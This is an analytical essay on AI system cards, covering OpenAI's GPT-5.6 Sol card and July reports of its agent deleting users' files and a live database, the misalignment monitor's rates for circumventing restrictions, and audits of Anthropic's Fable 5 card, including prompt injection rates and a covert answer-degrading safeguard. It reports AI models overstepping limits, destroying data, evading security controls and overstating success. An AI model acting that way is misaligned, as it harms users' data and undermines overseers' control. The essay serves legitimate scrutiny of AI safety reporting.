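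These passages don't exactly describe what happened in July. In the card's virtual machine example, Sol knew the names didn't match and went ahead. But Shumer lost his files to a botched command, and Lemos's project had the wrong address in its settings. The clean-up that Kudish hadn't requested is the closest to the behaviour in the card. A careful reader of section 7.2 would have known that Sol could destroy data without permission, but not that a routine clean-up might empty a home directory.

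### How often it happened in OpenAI's simulation

An automated monitor reads the model's chain of thought and grades misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Most of what it finds is minor, such as the model overstating its success. Level 3 is behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". OpenAI's examples are deleting cloud data without approval, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 applies only if the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan, and the monitor has given that grade only in artificial tests of the monitor.

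Reaching the top of the scale therefore depends on what the model is trying to do, not on how much the user loses. A model that wiped a company's only database through overeagerness would stay at level 3. An honest mistake might get a lower grade or none at all, although OpenAI lists carelessness with destructive actions as a form of misalignment.

OpenAI gives the rates of level 3 behaviour only in a chart. In the text, OpenAI says that Sol does these things more often than GPT-5.5 and that the rates are low, whereas it gives the actual rates for forbidden sexual content. Readers of the chart have reported very different numbers. Some press reports gave 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the longest bar as 0.00251, or about 0.25%. Mowshowitz reads the bar the same way and identifies it as the rate for circumventing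 restrictions.

The longest bar is about 13 times the press figure for Sol, so the two can't be the same measurement. The press figures may come from a shorter bar for another kind of misbehaviour, possibly destructive actions, but the card's text has no numbers to check this against. Quoting either figure as the rate at which Sol deletes files would be a mistake.

The rates come from deployment simulation on OpenAI staff's coding sessions. Each model redid a session's final turn, roughly the agent's work after the user's last message, while another model simulated the tools so that nothing real could be damaged. The rates are therefore shares of final turns, not of users or of whole projects, which may run to many turns. Transformer's "1 in 400 tasks" is a fair paraphrase only if each task is one turn long.

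The table shows the same rates in three forms.

| Reported rate of level 3 behaviour | Share of final turns | About one in | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, press reports | 0.003% | 33,000 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, press reports | 0.019% | 5,300 | 190 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, longest bar in the chart | 0.251% | 400 | 2,510 |

According to the press figures, Sol misbehaved about six times as often as GPT-5.5, though the figures are so heavily rounded that the true ratio could be anywhere from about five to nearly eight. The ratio sounds alarming, but it doesn't show how rare the behaviour was to begin with. It is the right figure for a developer deciding whether to switch from GPT-5.5, because habits that were safe enough with the old model may not be with the new one.

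The same change is an increase of 0.016 percentage points, which sounds like nothing. Most people have little feel for a number like 0.019% and will probably take it to mean "never". The percentage still gives a sensible idea of the risk in a single turn, as long as the reader also considers what could be lost.

Cases per million is a useful measure for someone responsible for many turns. The press figures work out to 190 serious oversteps per million turns, 160 more than with GPT-5.5. A company with a large engineering team, or OpenAI itself, should expect some of these.

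A developer who gives an agent 50 instructions a day would see one such action roughly every five months at the lower rate for Sol, and every eight working days at the higher one. This assumes that ordinary use resembles OpenAI's, which it may not. OpenAI's staff often run the model at its highest reasoning effort, which the company suspects contributes to these actions, and it cautions that its results do not directly measure safety outside the company.

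"Low" can fairly describe all these rates, but a rate that would be fine for clumsy answers might be unacceptable for lost data. The summary gives readers neither the rate nor the kind of harm.

### The warning and the four tests

The card was easy to find, but readers could easily miss the warning in it. A developer worried about losing data would probably check the contents page and turn to section 3.3, "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions", where they would find the reassurance that Sol remains strong. The account of the virtual machines is ten pages later, under a heading about forecasting misaligned behaviour with deployment simulation.

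Developers who reached the story in the card would have understood it easily, but they would have had more trouble judging how much it mattered, because the text includes no rates. So lay readers' difficulty understanding the card can't be the whole problem in this case. It isn't known whether Shumer, Lemos or Kudish had read the card.

Outsiders couldn't check the rates because the coding sessions are private. The July reports don't help much either. After the deletions, Sottiaux wrote that they happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, but that is hard to evaluate without the number of cases and sessions.

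The warning did worst on the last test, which was whether readers could act on it. Supervising an agent is hard when a single command can erase a folder before anyone has read the command. Mowshowitz objected to the advice before the general release, writing, "Users are increasingly not supervising the work. That's the whole idea." Transformer also argued in advance that people without much coding knowledge probably wouldn't notice a mistake until the damage was done.

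Section 7.2 does not tell users to keep the sandbox on, make backups or keep the agent away from live databases. News coverage gave more practical advice. The Indian Express suggested making backups, which saved Kudish's files, and not giving the agent access to production systems. Ticong suggested requiring separate approval for deletions and database resets.

### In OpenAI's defence

OpenAI had been candid. It published embarrassing examples from its own offices, put the tendency in the first summary point and told users that the new model was worse than the old one in this respect. In its report on Sol, METR (2026) credits the company for monitoring internal use and being willing to share the incidents it found. METR adds that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. If companies get bad press mainly for the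 faults they disclose, they will have a reason to disclose less.

OpenAI can also point out that the affected users had switched off protections. Shumer acknowledged using full-access mode, and Lemos reportedly used it too. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes the mode as inherently risky. A developer who lets an agent run any command on a computer without backups accepts some risk, whichever model the agent uses.

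This is a reasonable point, but it has limits. Sottiaux himself wrote that the deletions were "not how we want the system to behave", even in full-access mode without the sandbox or auto review. A user can also accept that an agent might make mistakes without expecting it to delete the whole home directory.

A few reports don't establish how often this happens, and The Indian Express cautioned that there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Lemos wrote that no other model had done this to him, but that is one person's experience. Shumer's post had 4.5 million views, so the story spread widely even though only a handful of cases were reported. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an incident record whose text is labeled "AI generated", states that the incidents affected users "globally", but a few posts are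 weak evidence for that.

The small number of reports doesn't show that OpenAI's forecast was too high, either. Many users who lose something never post about it, and some level 3 behaviour, such as copying credentials, might go unnoticed. The July cases are best treated as proof that the harm can happen outside OpenAI, but they can't show whether the rate there is nearer to 0.019% or 0.25%, or well below both.

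### Would a warning in the product have worked better?

A warning in Codex could have appeared when a developer was deciding whether to turn on full-access mode, and it would have reached people who never open a system card. It could also have been specific, for example: "The agent can delete any file on this computer. Make a backup first." That is more useful than "supervise the agent's work", and it doesn't require the reader to interpret a percentage.

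A warning message might still have failed. Full-access mode is for people who don't want interruptions, and many of them would probably click past the warning. A message about local files also wouldn't have helped Lemos, who needed to know that his test settings pointed to a live database.

OpenAI's remedies mostly didn't depend on people reading about the risk. Sottiaux listed three: updating the developer message, guiding more users towards safer permission modes, and adding safeguards to the software around the model. The developer message contains instructions for the model, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the update as a change to the developer documentation, which would have been a warning to people. The new message may be a partial return to the cautious prompting that OpenAI had stopped relying on for GPT-5.6.

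Automatic checks look more promising than warnings. According to the card, Sol describes planned deletions in its chain of thought more explicitly than GPT-5.5 does, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a better chance of catching them. A simpler rule would be to make the agent ask before it deletes anything outside its current project. The software would need to enforce that rule, because the model doesn't always ask. In OpenAI's tests of whether models get confirmation while operating a computer, Sol scored 0.93 in the general category. Mowshowitz commented that an employee who checks with you 93% of the time before doing something risky "does not inspire confidence".

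These protections matter even more for people using ChatGPT Work. A developer who sees "rm -rf" on the screen knows that it deletes files and might stop it in time. An accountant who has asked for a spreadsheet can't supervise the agent that way, however clear the card's instructions are.

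## Who reads system cards and who condenses them

No one seems to have published figures on how many people open a system card, how far they read or which parts they look at. The companies could probably find out. OpenAI, for example, gives each heading of some cards a separate web page, so it could compare visits to the introduction with visits to the known limitations. Those counts wouldn't show whether visitors understood what they saw.

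The evidence on who reads system cards is indirect. Some people clearly read them closely, because they write about them or use them at work. For example, Workroom Productions (2026), which publishes exercises for software testers, recommends the cards to testers for what they reveal about how the makers test a model. Such examples don't show how many people read the cards, and they show very little about ordinary users. There is better evidence on how much effort it takes to read a card.

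### Reading time

In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom of the newsletter Free Systems gathered 22 model and system cards containing roughly 476,000 words. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026), they report that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words and that Anthropic's were the longest. At that average, 22 documents would contain about 675,000 words, so the average can cover at most 15 of them. The rest must be much shorter model cards.

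At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed for ordinary prose, the average system card takes a little over two hours to read and the whole collection about 33 hours. Someone who stops to work out the tables and look up terms could easily take twice as long, or more than four hours for one card and over a week and a half of full-time work for the collection.

A regulator, or a company about to give a model access to its staff's email, can reasonably spend two hours reading a system card, but that is far too long for someone who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot about a prescription. Keeping up with new cards is harder still because developers release models so often. Of the 28 models in Free Systems' online index, 21 came out between April and September 2026.

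Anthropic's June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 had six pages of assessment and benchmarks, by Workroom Productions' count, while its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 pages. Much of the extra length is useful information that the older card lacked, including the risks of releasing the model, the model's honesty and evasiveness, and a psychologist's analysis of it.

### Why shorter cards would still be hard to compare

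Campsie and colleagues list length as one of four problems, and the other three would remain if every card were ten pages long.

Some system cards consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others give more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it. Some contain dozens of numerical results and others only a handful. xAI published no extensive documentation for any Grok model before Grok 4.6, in August 2026. Developers often have good reasons to write their own tests, since existing ones may miss the risks that worry them, but this means two long cards can have few results in common.

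Even when two companies report the same benchmark, their scores may not be very comparable. One company might run all the tasks and another a subset, or one might give its model more time to reason or better tools. Suppose one model scores 80% with web access and another scores 76% without it. A reader can't tell from these scores which model is better, and may not notice the difference in conditions if it appears only in a footnote.

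Benchmarks also become saturated, as OpenAI's hacking puzzles did. A successor to GPT-5.6 Sol could be far more dangerous and score only three points higher on them. Developers can switch to a harder test, but then nobody can compare the new scores with last year's.

Some of the most important properties are the hardest to measure. OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model", but no common scale exists for comparing that claim with Anthropic's claims about Claude. Campsie and colleagues note that evaluation awareness makes measurement harder still.

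### From 28,000 words to a trading card

The three writers then tried to fit the most useful parts of each release onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, has 28 cards covering nine developers.

The card for GPT-6 Astra has a picture, a capability score of 99, the labels "reasoning", "mathematics" and "agentic", and the length of OpenAI's original, 28,000 words. A 26-word description of an "ability" called "Beyond the Ceiling" covers Astra's results in advanced mathematics and unfamiliar games, and the large amount of work it still leaves unfinished in tests of business processes. The card also lists benchmark scores, including 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning.

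This is a clever way to get people to look. In a few seconds, a visitor can see what Astra is good at, learn one of its weaknesses and compare Astra with another model. Printing the length of the original is a good idea because it reminds people how much the card leaves out.

The most serious loss when system cards are condensed is the information about how the scores were measured. Campsie and colleagues complain that developers measure the same thing in different ways, but a row of identically formatted cards makes the numbers look comparable whether or not they are. A score of 99.9 is a good example of the saturation that Campsie and colleagues describe.

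The emphasis also changes. Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity is probably what an outsider most needs to know about the model, but it appears in neither the three labels nor the ability text. The site invites visitors to assess each model's safety evidence and look for gaps in the reporting, but the first number they see is for capability. A higher number means a better card in a card game, but a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

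A copied score can also go out of date when the developer corrects the original, as OpenAI did with Astra's HealthBench results. Free Systems can update a web page, but it is also taking sign-ups for a printed deck, and it can't correct those cards once people have them.

### Long reviews, letter grades and chatbot summaries

Zvi Mowshowitz reviews individual system cards in his newsletter. Campsie and colleagues describe these reviews as often "book-length" and say that he effectively reconstructs the evidence and caveats for his readers. They call this work unparalleled, but also see it as a sign of how hard the cards have become to follow.

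His reviews can include details that a summary would leave out, such as Sol's lower score for avoiding data overwrites. But a book-length review doesn't save much time. Readers get a knowledgeable person's opinion of which passages matter, and they depend on his judgment. People who already follow AI closely probably benefit most.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) condenses much more, giving nine AI companies letter grades for safety. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts assessed the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, and the institute averaged their grades. The evidence included model cards, research papers, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a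 C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index's great strength is that its letter grades are easy to understand, but they look more definite than the scores behind them. On the institute's scale, a B- is worth 2.7 points and a C+ 2.3. Anthropic scored 2.66 and got a C+, missing a B- by 0.04 points. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C, missing a C+ by 0.02. The institute evidently rounds down. If it had rounded to the nearest grade, six of the nine companies would have received higher grades and only Mistral would have failed.

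The overall grade also hides large differences between areas. Anthropic received a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for "existential safety", which includes its strategy for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. Some indicators have little to do with test results. The information-sharing grade, for instance, depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

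The index is best treated as a panel's judgment of companies. It can help a voter or a journalist see which companies are ahead, but it won't help someone choose between two models from the same company. The reviewers' written reasons and recommendations are more informative than the letter grades. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-5.6 and Astra.

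Many readers presumably give the card to a chatbot and ask for the main points, although there don't seem to be any figures on this either. One small sign of the habit is that the link to Mowshowitz's review in the Free Systems post carries a tag that ChatGPT adds to links in its answers. Even people who study the cards may be using a chatbot to find relevant material.

Unlike the other intermediaries, a chatbot lets readers ask about their own situation. An accountant could ask what might go wrong if the model handled her clients' files. The answer might be very good, but it might also contain an invented figure or leave out something important, such as the rates of Sol's most serious misbehaviour, which appear only in a chart. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an OpenAI card is also relying on the company's own product to describe the company's faults. The answer won't necessarily be biased,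 but the reader can't easily tell whether it is.

| Intermediary | Keeps | Drops | Who can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems' trading cards | Headline scores, main strengths, length of the original | Test conditions and most caveats | The site's makers, if someone checks the original and tells them |
| Mowshowitz's reviews | Detailed evidence and caveats, with his opinions | Relatively little, so they are very long | Mowshowitz, his readers or the developer, in public |
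| AI Safety Index | A ranking of companies, with reasons | Differences between a company's models; later evidence | Companies and researchers can dispute the evidence, but not a particular reviewer's grade |
| Chatbot summary | Whatever the reader asks about | Hard to predict | Usually only the reader |

When an intermediary publishes its version, other people can spot the mistakes. For example, the index's summary refers to "eight companies" and then names nine. A doubtful grade is harder to challenge because the institute keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential. Usually only the user sees a chatbot's answer, and a person who wanted a summary is unlikely to check it against 30,000 words.

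Developers know their own cards best, so they are well placed to correct other people's summaries, but they have much more reason to complain about a mistake that makes a model look dangerous than about one that makes it look safe. Everyone who condenses a card also repeats any errors in the original. Finding those errors takes something more like Simula's audit of Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

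### What campaigners and lawyers made of AI documentation

Some people read AI documentation on behalf of others. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 of them between July and October 2023. Thirteen worked in civil society organisations, and six were lawyers with experience of AI regulation. Sixteen of the 19 were in the United States.

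In hour-long sessions, participants first described the questions that an ideal document would answer. They then chose a type of document from a list that included Google's model cards, Microsoft's Transparency Notes and Meta's system cards, and said what they thought as they read a completed example. Finally, they discussed how companies could be more accountable. The researchers grouped the participants' concerns into four barriers to protecting the public.

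The participants found that the documents focused on matters such as training data and accuracy, while the people they worked for needed to know what might happen when someone used the system. One lawyer said that a card for a face recognition program separated the discussion from the uses of the model, "which is where the harms happen". A researcher who read Meta's card for the Instagram feed wanted the full list of ranking rules, suspecting that the company had picked a harmless one as its example.

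The participants expected companies to document the systems that made them look good and keep quiet about the ones that most needed outside scrutiny. They also thought company lawyers would discourage any written admission of a known harm.

Transparency becomes a substitute for action. One researcher said transparency was the least controversial thing to ask for, and that it wasn't always clear what anyone did with the information. Another participant thought the limitations in Microsoft's note on a tool that detects emotion in text were so serious that listing them was not enough.

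Some participants felt that the Transparency Notes shifted responsibility to users, because the company mainly told customers to make good choices when it should have explained its own choices.

This small study collected opinions, and the participants' suspicions about companies' motives aren't evidence of those motives. The researchers did the work at Microsoft, and some people refused on moral grounds to take part in research funded by a technology company, so the sample may lean towards people friendlier to the industry. The documents were also much shorter than today's system cards. One participant complained that powerful technology was being released with only a "quite thin amount of documentation", which is no longer the usual complaint.

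Some of the concerns have held up better than others. The participants would probably not have expected OpenAI to publish a story about its own model destroying a colleague's work. But OpenAI's accompanying advice to supervise the agent is a good example of shifting responsibility to users. The complaint about transparency also still seems right, because these readers wanted something they could use to protect people and mostly found descriptions of a model.

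### A card for people with a decision to make

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Online platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, but this method can't detect new ones. ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, says in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that no one had published a model card for this kind of classifier before.

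OpenAI knows quite well who will read this card. It offers the classifier free to organisations that apply, and it approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Most readers are therefore staff who run safety systems. They have to decide how high an image must score before a person looks at it, how many reviewers they need and which other tools to run alongside the classifier.

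A lower cut-off score catches more abuse but also sends more harmless pictures to the reviewers. The card explains why results from a test set can be misleading. A classifier might catch 90% of abuse images and wrongly flag one harmless image in a thousand. In a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it would flag about 900 abuse images and one harmless one, so nearly every flag would be correct. On a site with a million uploads, 100 of them abusive, it would flag 90 abuse images and about 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in ten would be correct, and a team that had planned its staffing around the test result would have too few reviewers.

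Such a team can start from OpenAI's own estimate. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as much abuse as OpenAI's existing system. The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This is the same result, because finding the same number of abuse images among about half as many flags doubles the share of flags that are correct.

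Outside specialists welcomed the card, including Margaret Mitchell, who helped to invent model cards. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, she and her co-authors (Rodriguez, Matias et al., 2026) say that the field now has the information it needs to use a child-safety system as effectively as possible. They explain that performance figures help organisations decide where to set the cut-off and when to involve human reviewers, and help researchers see what needs improving.

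The card also shows that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A safety team that knows this can lower its cut-off, send more borderline images to reviewers or avoid relying on this classifier alone. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and show improvement.

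The praise comes partly from Camille François, who co-wrote the article and works at ROOST, a nonprofit that worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to ROOST's review software. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* names OpenAI as one of the four companies that formed ROOST. The article François co-wrote appeared eight days after the card, so it shows that specialists expect the information to be useful, but not yet that any platform has caught more abuse because of it.

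The card's results are also hard to compare or check. Other providers haven't published equivalent figures, so nobody can say whether their classifiers treat Black children any better. Independent testing is difficult because possessing the images is a crime in most places. ROOST says that OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun its own research into the accuracy of these tools.

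Even so, this card gave its readers much more to act on than most system cards do, partly because it was candid and partly because specialists had said in advance what they needed. Earlier in 2026, several of them, including François, Matias and Mitchell, had argued in print that safety teams lacked the information to set cut-offs, plan human review and understand where a tool might fall short. The card has sections on intended uses, on how to use the classifier and on fitting it into a wider safety system. OpenAI was also candid about GPT-5.6, but that model's card covers intended uses in a footnote.

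This was much easier because the classifier does one job, like the smile detector in the original model card paper, and its users face roughly the same choices. GPT-5.6 can write a fairy tale, advise a doctor or delete a database, so no single set of instructions would suit all its users. But OpenAI could still write for particular groups, such as developers deciding whether to turn on full-access mode.

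## What an outside audit found in Anthropic's report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

People who summarize a system card usually have to take the company's claims on trust. Researchers at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, examined how well Anthropic supports its claims in the 319-page system card it published on 9 June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

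Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that send risky requests, such as those about biology or hacking, to an older model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners who defend critical software.

### How Simula judged the card

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the institute's full report. The researchers compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They judged how open and checkable the documents were, and did not set out to test the models.

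They would have had little time to test them anyway. According to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*, the US government forced Fable 5 offline after three days. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign staff, from using the models, and Anthropic complied by shutting them down for everyone. The models were still offline when Simula published its summary.

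The researchers had four main criticisms. Outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest scores. Anthropic's summary is reassuring even though the report also shows declines in safety. Anthropic added a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user. It also stopped disclosing some details about contamination, which happens when a model has seen test material during training.

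Simula found similar problems in the OpenAI and Google cards. It also credited Anthropic with saying more than either company about contamination and how its models compare with competitors'.

### Scores that outsiders can't reproduce

Some of the headline results depend on Anthropic's internal test software, methods it keeps private, large amounts of computing or configurations that customers can't get. The *System Card* (2026) has examples of most of these. FrontierSWE, a test of long engineering projects, gives the model up to 20 hours for each of 17 tasks. Anthropic ran it five times, so repeating it on one model could take 1,700 hours of the model's time. Anthropic built one of its hacking tests itself, and many of the scores in its main results table are for Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

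The filters also affect test scores. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts, a filter handed the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Outside testers had the same trouble during the few days when Fable 5 was available. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the evaluation company Vals AI, including one of graduate-level science questions. On that test, the score was 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the second highest on Vals AI's list. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the score was 55.56%, which ranked 94th. The first figure is more useful to customers who have switched on the fallback model, and the second to those who haven't.

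Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scored 59.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. This score may be right even if nobody can reproduce it. In an outside run of the test, Fable 5 scored 53% and refused 9% of the questions. If the testers marked refusals as wrong, Fable 5 got about 58% of the remaining questions right, close to the score reported for Mythos 5. This is only a rough check, because the refused questions may have been easier or harder than the others.

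Even a successful reproduction leaves some uncertainty. The organisation that runs the Terminal-Bench leaderboard tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and got 81%, while Anthropic ran the same configuration and got 83%. That difference is larger than the 0.7-point gap the card reports between Opus 4.8 (82.7%) and GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own coding software (83.4%), so the test can't really show which of those two models is better. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both the 81% and 83% results, since many readers would otherwise have treated the 0.7-point gap as meaningful.

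### Safety declines beneath a reassuring summary

Simula's researchers call this the clearest sign of "the model being presented better than the evidence shows". They name three declines, one of which is the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was more likely than earlier models to undermine safety research. The other two concern self-harm and prompt injection, and the card has enough detail to check them.

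To test how its models handle self-harm, Anthropic has another model play a user in long conversations and counts how often the tested model responds appropriately throughout. It runs the test through the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude, and again with the instructions that Claude gets in Anthropic's own app.

| Model | Appropriate conversations, API | Appropriate conversations, Anthropic's app |
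|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% (± 13) | Not available there |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 54% (± 14) | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |

Mythos 5 has the lowest score in the API column, but the margins of error are wide. If they are the usual 95% margins, the 16-point drop from Mythos Preview could be chance, but the 20-point drop from Sonnet 4.6 probably isn't. Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and also judged Mythos 5 slightly weaker than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's app, however, Fable 5 did better than both older models tested there.

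Simula is therefore right about the decline but a little too harsh about how quietly Anthropic reported it. Anthropic opens the relevant paragraph of the executive summary by saying the new models perform similarly to previous ones, but two sentences later it mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm.

The summary is more misleading about the fix. Anthropic writes there that updated instructions in its app "largely dealt with" the problems. Seventy-six pages later, it reports that the update only partly stopped the model from endorsing users' reluctance to seek professional help, and did less to stop it from agreeing that self-harm is an effective way to cope. The update also did nothing for people who use Fable 5 through other companies' products. Anthropic encourages those companies to add similar safeguards, but a distressed person using one of their chatbots can't know whether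 they have.

Simula's finding on prompt injection depends on which model Mythos 5 is compared with. In one test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts to hijack the model in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of the attempts succeeded, or about 36 out of 8,000, spread over eight scenarios. None succeeded against Mythos Preview. Against Opus 4.8, the best Claude model the public could use until then, 7.03% succeeded, spread over 23 scenarios. Someone switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 got a model that was much harder to attack.

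The summary does place Mythos 5 between the other two models on coding safety. But the result it highlights with "notably" is the record low on a different prompt injection test, from the security company Gray Swan. Claude models have scored close to the best possible on that test for several releases, and Anthropic warns elsewhere in the card that fixed sets of known attacks can create "a false sense of security".

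Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, is even more flattering than the card's summary. Its paragraph on alignment compares Mythos 5's rate of misaligned behaviour only with that of Opus 4.8, and describes the two as similar. The card's summary adds that Mythos 5 is "slightly behind Mythos Preview".

Simula argues that declines like these are an industry-wide pattern, and points to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, had also noticed "backsliding" in one of OpenAI's tests of misaligned behaviour, although he found the chart hard to read. Anthropic isn't alone, but two companies are too few to establish an industry-wide trend.

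### The hidden safeguard

The third criticism concerns a passage that is no longer in the card. It was on page 13 of the first version, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic didn't want Fable 5 to speed up rival developers whose models might have weaker safeguards, so it set out to limit the model's help with building advanced language models.

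In the original wording, quoted by Willison, Anthropic wrote that this safeguard "will not be visible to the user", whereas Fable 5's other filters notify the user when they pass a request to an older model. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by rewriting the prompt, adjusting the activity inside the model or applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

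AI researchers found the passage within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball calling it "secret sabotage". The day after the release, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson said, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

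Anthropic explained its reasoning in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company said that attackers can probe a visible filter to learn what triggers it, so a visible filter has to be broader and blocks more harmless requests. It had therefore preferred a narrow, invisible one. Mowshowitz thought users couldn't be expected to live with the suspicion that Claude might be quietly weakening its answers. He called the quick reversal "A+ work" but gave the explanation a B-. Willison welcomed the change but wished Anthropic had dropped this kind of refusal altogether.

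Anthropic updated the card on 11 June, before the shutdown. Simula's summary criticises the hidden version without mentioning that Anthropic had replaced it. The company doesn't seem to have replied publicly to the audit itself.

Simula describes the safeguard as working "without explicitly telling users", which is true of the product, but Gizmodo noted that Anthropic had been upfront in the system card about what it planned to do. The disclosure worked very well for readers with the right expertise, who found the few sentences in a 319-page document, understood them and got the company to change the product in two days.

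### Less detail about contamination

If the answers to a test were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. This is a particular worry with SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software, because the original fixes are often online.

Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on one version of SWE-bench. For details of its "memorization screening", Anthropic refers readers to its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published two months earlier. Readers can learn there how the company screens for memorised answers, but that card covers a different model. The SWE-bench section for Mythos 5 doesn't report how many of the model's correct answers might have come from memory, or how much the score would fall without them.

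This supports Simula's finding that Anthropic has become less forthcoming, and is compatible with its judgment that Anthropic still discloses more than OpenAI and Google. For example, the Fable 5 card includes an appendix with the blocklist that Anthropic used for Humanity's Last Exam.

### What readers can learn without access to the model

An expert who has only the documents can check whether they are consistent. The first version of the Fable 5 card gave the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. Anywhere in those two weeks, a careful reader could have noticed. Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. (For the next version of the model, in September, it moved to "low" on purpose.)

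An expert can also see what has changed since the last card. Anthropic used to report how well its models resisted malicious users on Gray Swan's test, as well as attacks hidden in the material a model reads. It dropped the results for malicious users, explaining in a footnote that the section is about attacks by third parties. The explanation is reasonable, but readers can no longer see whether the model got worse on the omitted tests.

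To find omissions, readers need a clear idea of what a card should contain. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) is a good example of a systematic approach. Two people coded 12 system cards, along with benchmark papers and outside evaluations, for what they disclosed about contamination. They looked only at the first capability score in each document's main text, so that they could compare a card with 50 tests to a report with one. A developer that denied contamination without explaining how it had checked got credit only for the assurance.

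Expert readers can also compare a card with outside findings. Under Anthropic's rules, one sign that a model has reached a threshold for automated research is that AI has doubled the company's pace of progress. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

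METR's estimate was for a different internal model, and 1.9 is less than two, so Anthropic may have been right. But the estimate makes it hard to see how the company could be confident. Mowshowitz could make this argument from outside the company only because METR had examined Anthropic's models and research.

Outside readers can't detect some other errors. On 25 June, Anthropic also corrected its account of the BenchCAD benchmark, which had described a grading change that Anthropic hadn't yet made when it ran the test. The description was plausible, so readers would have needed the test records to find the error.

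The self-harm scores have a similar problem because they depend on what Anthropic counts as an appropriate response, and a psychiatrist who read the conversations might disagree with many of the grades. Only Anthropic knows which tests it ran and chose not to publish.

Access to the public model would help with some of this, though less than it might seem. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the hidden safeguard shows why promises about a model's training aren't enough. Companies can also change how a model behaves while it is running, so the paper calls for guarantees about that too. Without them, outsiders testing a public product can't be sure they are testing the model described in the card.

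### Will the cards get worse?

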